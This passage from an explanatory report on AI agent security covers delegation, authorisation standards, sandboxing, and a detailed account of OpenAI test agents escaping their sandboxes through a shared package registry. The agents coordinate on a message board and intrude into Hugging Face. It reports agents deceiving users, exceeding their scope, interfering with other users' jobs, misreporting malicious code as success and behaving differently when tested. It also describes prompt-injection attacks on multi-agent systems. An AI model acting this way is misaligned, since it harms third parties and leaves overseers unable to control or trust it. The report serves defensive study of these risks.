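These two cases don't make clear whether the agents knew they were exceeding their users' wishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects cases in which it judges that the agent did know. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 as of June 2026. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Examples of overreach include breaking out of a sandbox and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have (METR, 2026). METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

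METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, and participating companies supplied two more anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use. Of these 24, 21 are from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from a single OpenAI blog post, so they don't include the Replit or PocketOS cases. Anthropic's large share may mostly reflect how much it publishes.

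The catalogue can't show how often these incidents occur, because METR selected the cases and does not compare them with the number of tasks that agents completed. METR's own tests produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The public descriptions were often short, which made grading harder. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the scores within each severity tier, and seven of the incidents involve that same model.

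None of the 44 agents managed to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. These findings are encouraging, but they cover only the cases in the catalogue, and an agent that had successfully hidden its actions would be unlikely to appear there. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

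## Subagents and delegated work

When the office assistant starts a subagent to research the supplier, it hands over some of the employee's authority along with some of the work. The subagent works from what the main agent's model wrote for it, without seeing the employee's request. The main agent then acts on what the subagent reports.

### One handover, step by step

The supplier's invoice gives a new bank account, so the main agent's model writes a brief asking whether the supplier's website mentions the change. The harness starts a subagent with that brief, and how much else the subagent sees depends on the harness. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which each agent has its own context, and information passes between agents only through messages and files in a shared folder. In that harness, the subagent would not know that the new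 account number had arrived by email unless the brief mentioned it. The brief can also hide where an instruction came from. If a stranger's email has already influenced the main agent, the stranger's request can reach the subagent in the main agent's own words.

The harness also gives the subagent tools and credentials. Web fetching would be enough here, but a harness may copy everything the main agent has. Granting only what the task needs means translating a brief in ordinary language into exact permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, calls the task an agent's "mission" and leaves this translation out of scope.

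When the subagent requests a file, the service that holds the file receives a credential. Kasselman and colleagues want an access token to name both the agent and the person it acts for. In practice, companies that run many agents often use one credential for all of them, as *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft from an author at Anthropic, reports. The person who creates an agent usually isn't the person who can issue credentials for it. With a shared credential, the service can't identify which agent requested the file.

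Finally, the subagent writes a report, and the harness adds it to the main agent's context as a tool result. Suppose the subagent reports that the supplier has confirmed the new account. The main agent can't tell from the report whether the subagent read the supplier's own website or a page that a fraudster put up. The subagent had the page's address, but nothing required it to include the address in the report.

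### Full, narrowed and outside authority

| Arrangement | What belongs inside the boundary | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent with all the main agent's permissions | Both agents, as one system with one reach | The firm and the vendor, if the harness logs each agent separately |
| Subagent with fewer permissions | Both agents, with a trust boundary between them | The firm can inspect the permissions; the harness enforces them |
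| Subagent run by another organisation | The request and the answer; the other agent is outside the component list, but may be within reach | Each side can check the other's credentials; only the other organisation can inspect its agent |

Giving a subagent every permission is simple but adds no protection. An attacker who hijacks the subagent through a web page can use the employee's mail and files just as if the main agent had read the page. The subagent may even be easier to fool, because it lacks the conversation that would have made the page's request look odd.

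A harness can enforce narrower permissions without relying on either model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that first uses trusted input to limit the authority available to the whole task. It then gives each agent its own capability tokens and keeps them outside the models' contexts. The harness checks every tool call against the calling agent's capabilities. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise argues that an agent should not impersonate its user, and that a system should check each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it received.

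Narrow permissions limit what a subagent can do directly, but it can have wider effects if the main agent relies on its reports. For example, a research subagent that can't send mail could still file a false report about a supplier's bank, which could lead the main agent to tell the accounts department to pay.

Kasselman and colleagues note that what looks like a tool may itself be an agent, so a firm may use another organisation's agent without realising it. If a supplier runs an agent to answer questions about invoices, the firm can't see its instructions or control what it does with the information it receives. The firm can still limit what the supplier's agent may ask for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for the requests that follow. With that separation, the two agents could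 discuss an invoice without the supplier's agent gaining access to the firm's shared drive.

### A reader without tools

Security is a good reason to use subagents. Suppose one agent can only read the web, while another has access to the mail and files but never opens a web page. A hostile page can then hijack only the web-reading agent, which has little information to leak beyond its task instructions. Some designs for information-flow control start from this kind of quarantined agent.

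A subagent that reads untrusted content can pass an attack to the rest of the system through its report. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks in which specialised agents read files, browse the web, and write or run code. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to open a web page that an attacker controlled. The page's content imitated the routine status messages that agents use to coordinate their work. The reading agent passed it on, and the system then ran the attacker's code through an agent that could execute programs.

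This happened in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. For individual models, the rate ranged from 2% to 100%. Three older prompt injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues call the subagents confused deputies because they return an attacker's request as a trusted agent's report.

Some agents noticed the danger, but this did not always stop others from ordering or running the harmful code. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported only success to the coordinating agent, which then ordered it to run the code. In another run, one agent refused to write harmful code, a second wrote it with a warning not to execute it, and a third executed it.

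The models date from 2024, and the researchers left the frameworks close to their default settings, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an attack would work now. This kind of attack can still work in any system whose coordinator acts on free text from a subagent. Removing the reading agent's tools doesn't prevent this if the coordinator can call on another agent's tools.

A ceiling for the whole task, as in CapScope, would help more. Handling an invoice doesn't require running downloaded programs, so the harness could refuse to run them whichever agent made the call. It would still have to allow some use of the mail tool, which the task needs. The harness could also restrict the report's form, for example by accepting only a yes or no on whether the supplier's website shows the new account number. This would prevent a hostile page from passing instructions through the report, though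 a false "yes" could still get a fraudulent invoice paid.

Using separate subagents to read web pages therefore seems worthwhile if the harness also limits the actions their reports can trigger. Otherwise, the firm has added a path from the web to its mail tool, and it may trust the reports that arrive this way more than it would trust a web page.

### Tracing a request back to a person

If the subagent asks the supplier's agent for a copy of an invoice, the supplier will want to know whether a real customer is behind the request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens for this. The first identifies the employee, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The employee signs the third, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and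 until when. The supplier can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents, and what that person has allowed.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as handling one invoice, from limits on resources, such as reading one folder. They recommend building on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. A language model could translate the employee's wishes into resource limits, which she would review before they took effect. This works only if she reads them carefully, and South and colleagues acknowledge that frequent approval requests lead people to approve without looking.

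The tokens also can't show that the employee wanted an action. An assistant hijacked by a stranger's email would still have valid tokens and pass the supplier's checks. Tracing is more useful afterwards, when the firm needs to find out which agent acted and withdraw its access.

Longer chains of delegation are harder to trace. OAuth tokens can already list the agents in a chain, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the list omits the limits set at each handover. If the main agent had allowed the subagent to read only one file, the token would give a later service both agents' names but not the one-file limit. The authorisation server also writes the list without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the work. Liu and colleagues propose adding a record of each delegation to the token.

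*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it in the chain. Withdrawing access is also complicated when several agents share a subagent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that can cancel one link and let the shared subagent keep working as long as another valid chain leads to it.

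Standards bodies are working on this, and little is settled. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) gives one count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group. Another IETF group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The draft mostly combines existing standards. For example, when an agent passes a request along a chain of internal services, it can exchange its access token for a short-lived one tied to a single transaction, which nobody can reuse for a larger amount.

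Kasselman and colleagues also say that the language model must never have access to credentials. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database got its token by searching files, so a firm following this rule would have to keep tokens out of any file the agent can read. Another of their rules requires the authorisation server to issue a grant that records the approval, so a click on "approve" in the agent's own window is not enough.

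In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked the public how an agent should prove that it acts on someone's behalf, and how to limit it to the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The paper concentrates on agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. NIST received over 600 formal responses and is planning a demonstration project, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

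The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, reports that current systems for agent identity can manage straightforward uses within one organisation but have difficulty when agents work across platforms or create further agents (summarised in The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) still lists delegation between organisations as an unsolved problem. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is developing an open standard for it called ODIS.

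Authorisation is more developed for payments, perhaps because an amount and a payee are easier to specify than a task like "deal with this invoice". *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of a transaction.

### Teams in which nobody checked the whole

Delegation can also fail when every agent is honest and stays within its permissions. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets on the test data. A single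 agent did the whole task, while the team's manager divided it into eight modules and gave one to each coder.

The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 and 5 points for the two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

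The coders shared a workspace and could run commands in it, so they could have tested the complete sepsis program, but each was briefed on only one module. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts for signs of what they call diffusion of responsibility. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the assembled program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, at least one agent noticed harm in only about 27% of ordinary team runs.

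Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task and 16% on the news task, though the news result was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that they observed these behaviours and did not assign them, so the percentages don't establish what caused the gap.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system helped more. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over ordinary teams, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone. That coder could already edit files in the shared workspace, so the improvement came from its new instructions.

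A coding subagent with permission to open only its own module could do less damage, but it couldn't test the complete program. A firm that narrows its subagents' permissions should therefore give an agent or a person enough access to check the combined result and a clear instruction to do so.

### Agents that serve different people

Agents can also affect each other without handing over any work. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests found each other through a shared service, and office agents will more often meet through a shared calendar or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied such interactions in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, comparing one coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In these teams, the agents have different principals, and nobody has told them whose wishes come first.

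In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The tools also let agents stop or shrink other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than other runs of the same scenario, so a firm that measured only total output might miss the problem. Another Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.

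A coordinator isn't always the better choice. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. Stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A coordinator also has every user's request in one context, so a hostile message to one user could affect what it does for the others. The experiments concerned ordinary requests and did not test this risk.

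In another setting, users shared a food order or booking, and one of them had made a specific request, such as wanting only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent this request to the agent that finalised the order or booking. But in only 47% to 67% of these runs was the request in that agent's context when it did so, because the agent often acted before the harness had delivered its messages. Standing instructions not to check out early or override other users improved the results of Claude teams but did not stop the overrides.

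Paliskara and colleagues then changed the tool server so that it would not complete an order while the agent had unread messages. They reran episodes in which teams had originally failed to honour the request. With this check, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% in reruns with no changes. For Sonnet 5 teams, the rates were 62% and 30%.

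## Sandboxing and the limits of isolation

Suppose the office assistant writes a short program to compare a year of the supplier's invoices with the firm's purchase orders. If the harness runs the program like any other on the employee's computer, it can open every file she can open and connect to anything she can reach. In a sandbox, it can use only some of those files and connections, even if a stranger's email influenced what the model wrote.

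### What a sandbox enforces

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Most sandboxes work by making some of these calls fail.

File rules list the folders that a program may read or change. The invoice program might be allowed to read the purchase orders and write only to a temporary folder. Process rules limit which other running programs it can see or interfere with, and often how much memory and processor time it can use. These rules also have to cover any programs it starts, or it could start one to get around them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex's limits apply to the package managers and test runners that Codex launches as well as to its own file operations.

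A sandbox can also block whole types of system call that the program shouldn't need. This protects against flaws in the kernel, which a program may exploit to escape every rule the kernel enforces. Finally, network rules either cut the program off completely or let it connect only to certain addresses. Restricted connections usually go through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that passes on approved requests.

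File and network rules depend on each other. Anthropic points out in Claude Code's documentation that a hijacked agent with an open network connection could send out the user's access keys, while one that can write to any file could alter system files to gain network access.

### Four kinds of isolation

| Kind of isolation | What the program shares with the host computer | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
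| Process-level rules | The kernel, the installed software, and any files the rules don't block | Very little slowdown, but some programs fail and need exceptions |
| Container | The kernel | Little slowdown, but someone has to build and update the software inside |
| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, but only through a substitute | Slower file and network operations; some programs don't work |
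| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | Memory for a second operating system; more to set up and more that can fail |

A container gives a program its own files, process list and network settings, so the container looks like a separate computer from the inside. But the program still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. A user-space kernel such as gVisor runs as an ordinary program and answers most of those calls itself, which leaves the contained program fewer ways to attack the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the host.

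Stronger kinds of isolation now add less overhead. Tangle's *Sandboxing and Safety*, a vendor's documentation, describes containers as suitable for most work and gVisor for cases where escape from a container is a concern. It also reports that Firecracker starts small virtual machines in milliseconds. But a virtual machine can still cause problems on an ordinary user's computer, which is why Anthropic moved Cowork's loop out of one.

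Even the strongest isolation leaves some things exposed, because an agent needs something to work on. A guidebook from the University of Cambridge describes a setup where the agent runs in a small virtual machine and can't see the host's running programs and secrets, or any files outside the project, unless the user passes them in. The Claude login token also stays on the host. But the agent has the project's files and a filtered internet connection, so it could still ruin the project or send it to an approved address.

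### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

On a developer's own computer, Codex and Claude Code both use process-level rules that the operating system enforces. They rely on Apple's built-in Seatbelt on a Mac and the bubblewrap program on Linux. Their defaults are quite different.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands in a sandbox, where they have no network access and can change files only in the current workspace. Codex asks the user before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. If the user turns on network access, commands can connect to any address unless she also enables a separate filter. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

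The cloud version of Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's computers. It first installs the software the task needs, with access to the network and any passwords the user has supplied. The passwords are removed before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline by default.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. It then covers shell commands, but not Claude's own tools for reading and editing files or the MCP servers on the user's computer. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put the commands, file tools and servers behind one boundary. If missing software prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

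Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. They can read nearly the whole computer, including files containing credentials, unless the user blocks access. The list of approved internet addresses starts empty, and in the ordinary manual mode Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new address.

The sandbox itself can cause a command to fail. Claude can then propose rerunning the command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. In manual mode the user must approve the rerun, in auto mode a classifier decides, and in a mode that bypasses permissions no approval is needed. If the user has previously told Claude Code to always allow that command, that permission also covers the rerun, though the user may not have considered where the command would run. An administrator can forbid such reruns.

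Both products stop sandboxed commands from changing some of the agent's settings. This addresses the attack that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, in which a coding agent could edit its list of permitted commands.

Claude Code can also hide credentials from the commands it runs. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real credential in requests to approved hosts. A hostile program can't steal the credential, but it can still use it on those hosts. If PocketOS had used this feature and approved Railway's address, the agent could still have deleted the database without seeing the token.

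### The confinement problem

Computer scientists knew long before language models that a sandboxed program can misuse the services it can access. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who wants to run somebody else's program on her data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the program can't access the owner's files, it could send the data to another program, or hide it in the bill for its own use, since the owner gets a copy. It could also vary the computer's workload in a pattern that another program can detect. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, because nobody had intended the workload to carry information.

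One remedy is to forbid the confined program from calling any other program, but Lampson thought this impractical. If the program may call others, each of them must be trustworthy or be confined as well.

A modern agent's sandbox often has this arrangement:

> **Agent's program** (inside the sandbox, no internet connection) → **proxy** (outside the sandbox, has an internet connection) → **approved websites**

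The agent's program has no internet connection, but it can do whatever the proxy will do for it. By Lampson's rule, the proxy has to be either trusted or confined. It can't be fully confined, because its job is to connect to the internet, so the firm has to trust it. The firm must trust that the proxy's code has no flaw that a request from inside could exploit, and that no website on the approved list would pass data to an outsider. Cowork's proxy let files out through an approved address without any flaw in its code.

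Claude Code's proxy works this way, and Anthropic describes its limits. By default, it checks the name of the website a program requests but can't read encrypted traffic. Approving a large site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account, may therefore let a program send data out. Allowing access to some services on the user's own computer is riskier still, because it effectively gives a program control of the whole machine.

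The proxy can be a search tool. Codex runs commands offline by default, but its web search tool still returns results, normally from an index that OpenAI maintains. Using the index protects the agent from pages that an attacker has just changed, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted because the index may contain hostile pages. An engineer who tested only whether commands could reach the internet would miss this way for outside text to enter the agent's context.

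### Guidance for testing laboratories

Isolation is harder for laboratories that test dangerous abilities, because they may need to give an agent hacking tools and computers to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its approach in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* in August 2025. Under this approach, testers decide separately on three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can run code, host isolation keeps it from escaping into the computer that runs the test, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can reach.

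The toolkit offers containers for getting started, Kubernetes for managing larger groups of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. In all of them, AISI's testing software, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. The model's requests therefore pass through a program that the sandboxed code can't normally alter. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day attack Inspect through the results sent back from the sandbox, and is considering defences.

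Separating the three decisions seems sensible, since a virtual machine does not limit an agent that has deliberately been given an open connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access used to be standard in AISI's own cyber tests and no longer is.

METR's Hawk platform has a strict isolation setting for high-risk tests, in which testers list the internet hosts that a sandbox may contact. They must separately permit web searches that the model's provider carries out. Those searches happen on the provider's computers, so a rule on the sandbox's connection would not stop them.

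### How often models leave

Researchers have measured both whether models can escape a sandbox when told to and whether they leave one unasked. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can escape when told to. The news site DIGIT reports that it has eighteen scenarios, ranging from simple configuration mistakes to combinations of several software flaws. Leading models frequently escaped sandboxes with misconfigurations that easily occur in everyday development. This suggests that a firm has more reason to worry about its own settings than about which of two good isolation products it uses.

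Anthropic tested the latter with Siren, which gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the useful item outside was a credential, a file or an imitation internet service. The instructions never allowed the model to leave the sandbox. Anthropic tested six Claude models without the safeguards it builds into its products.

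The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They rarely used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, doing so in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. Earlier models did so far more often, in 12.7% of scenarios for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Another Anthropic test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, measured how often a model used material from outside its sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. The rate was much lower for three newer models: Sonnet 5.5 (5.1%), Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and Mythos 5.2 (3.1%). Because the test measured use of outside material, the 3.1% doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox. A firm that wants to know whether its boundary will hold should pay more attention to the 21% to 32%. Even a model that only looks at a credential has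 brought it into its context, where a later mistake or a hostile message could expose it.

Some scenarios included instructions that gave the model wide powers on its computer, or asked for a thorough search and a list of the places it had looked. Removing such instructions lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by 6 points at most. The models seem to have reached outside mainly because they read their instructions as permission to look around, and less because of pressure to finish.

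Anthropic then told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and gave them six rules, including one to stop and report when the task required something they didn't have. This made them 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. When Anthropic combined the rules and the tool with auto mode, which checks actions before they run, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios.

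These measures take little effort and are probably worth adopting, but the rules work only when the model follows them. Siren's scenarios involved ordinary tasks, with no outsider trying to hijack the agent. A prompt injection that can override the employee's request might also override a rule about staying in the sandbox. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's warning that these measures don't replace configuring a sandbox correctly and repairing its flaws.

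Anthropic also cautions that Siren's rates are not estimates of how often models escape in real use. Every scenario had a weakness and something tempting behind it, while many real tasks have neither. Anthropic is not certain why the newer models did better, but it thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped.

The newer models may also have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a separate set of behavioural tests of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. It is therefore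 hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Anthropic has also searched transcripts of its recent tests of unreleased models for escapes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the company's sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Models did exploit several configuration mistakes, though without compromising anything outside. This agrees with AISI's finding about configuration, but correct settings are not always enough. In the July 2026 escape, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

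### What a sandbox cannot judge

A sandbox can check that a program is writing to a permitted folder or connecting to a permitted address, but even one that works perfectly can't determine whether the principal wanted the action. Prediction Guard, a security vendor, gives the example of an agent that uses an approved database tool to retrieve an entire customer table and sends it to an approved address. The sandbox raises no alert because the agent hasn't crossed any boundary.

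If a firm lets an AI office assistant email the accounts department, the sandbox will allow a request to pay a fraudster as readily as a request to pay the real supplier. An agent with permission to buy from an approved shop could still order the wrong item, or far too many of the right one.

Approval prompts are supposed to supply the missing judgment, but in a sandboxed agent they mostly appear when the agent tries to exceed its limits. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, because people tire of confirming every harmless command. Codex users can also hand approval requests to a reviewer agent, which looks for signs of data theft or destructive actions. The reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, so it doesn't check harmful changes inside the workspace that need none.

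A change made inside a sandbox can have effects outside it. A coding agent must be able to edit the project, and it might add a serious security flaw without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. The developer's computer is unharmed, but the flaw reaches customers if a colleague accepts the change and the company releases the software.

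## The OpenAI escape and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. But the sandboxes could all use the same package registry, a server that supplies software, and that server was connected to the internet.

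Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report covering events from April to July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examined the agents' messages and written reasoning.

### The intended isolation

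The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a program, which the agent is supposed to exploit to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It later found that its production harness and system prompt can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

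The agents ran their commands in containers and often needed to install software. OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public sites, so it ran a package registry on its own network. The registry fetched packages from the internet, kept copies and passed them to the containers. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on July 21, it described "a highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages through the registry.

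Many of the research workloads also shared one registry credential. OpenAI provided it so that agents could download packages, but it also let them leave files that other agents could read.

### A message board in the registry

Agents began misusing the registry during training, about two months before the attack. On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent tried to make the registry fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in the registry.

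Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note in the registry asking for it. On May 13, other agents started finding such notes and writing their own, and the registry became a message board. The shared credential allowed this, so the agents did not have to break in.

To reach the internet, agents had to exploit a vulnerability that made the registry send requests to outside addresses for them. They had done this by May 26, relying partly on information from the message board.

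OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the registry. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to a run whose agents were using the registry as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

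Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the registry caused an outage. Responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator access. They took the registry offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt registry running by July 6. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Rebuilding the registry erased the message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a side effect.

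According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or its significance at the time. Other staff had seen it in May and June, so it seems the information did not reach the right people. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7. It had fixed the vulnerability it knew about, but many sandboxes still shared one registry that had an internet connection.

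### From renewed internet access to the intrusion

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt registry. By then, OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with enough budget to run for days. That evening, an agent that could not solve its task left a request for help, which started what became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

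By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They gave each other assignments and warned each other about failed experiments. When the agent that started the board ran low on budget, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments.

On July 9, agents got more convenient internet access by taking over an application that a customer was running on another company's cloud service. The next day, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

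The intrusion began on July 11, when an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return confidential files, including credentials for its production systems. Hundreds of agents stopped working on other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, read a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

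About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and found that over 90% joined. Early on July 12, many agents stopped suddenly, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI did not yet know the agents were its own. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

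Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its agents' connection to the Hugging Face intrusion when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on July 20 and the public on July 21.

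### How the registry joined the agents

OpenAI had treated each agent as a separate system without internet access. The table compares the limits it relied on with what happened.

| Limit | What it was supposed to prevent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Control of the surrounding machine | On July 9, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes |
| Outbound network controls | Direct connections to the internet | They blocked an agent that tried to connect directly |
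| Registry as the only source of packages | Contact with outside sites | Vulnerabilities let agents send other requests through the registry |
| A separate sandbox for each agent | Contact between agents | Agents left notes in the registry for each other |
| Removal of the shared credential in July | Further misuse of the registry | Agents could still leave notes without it |

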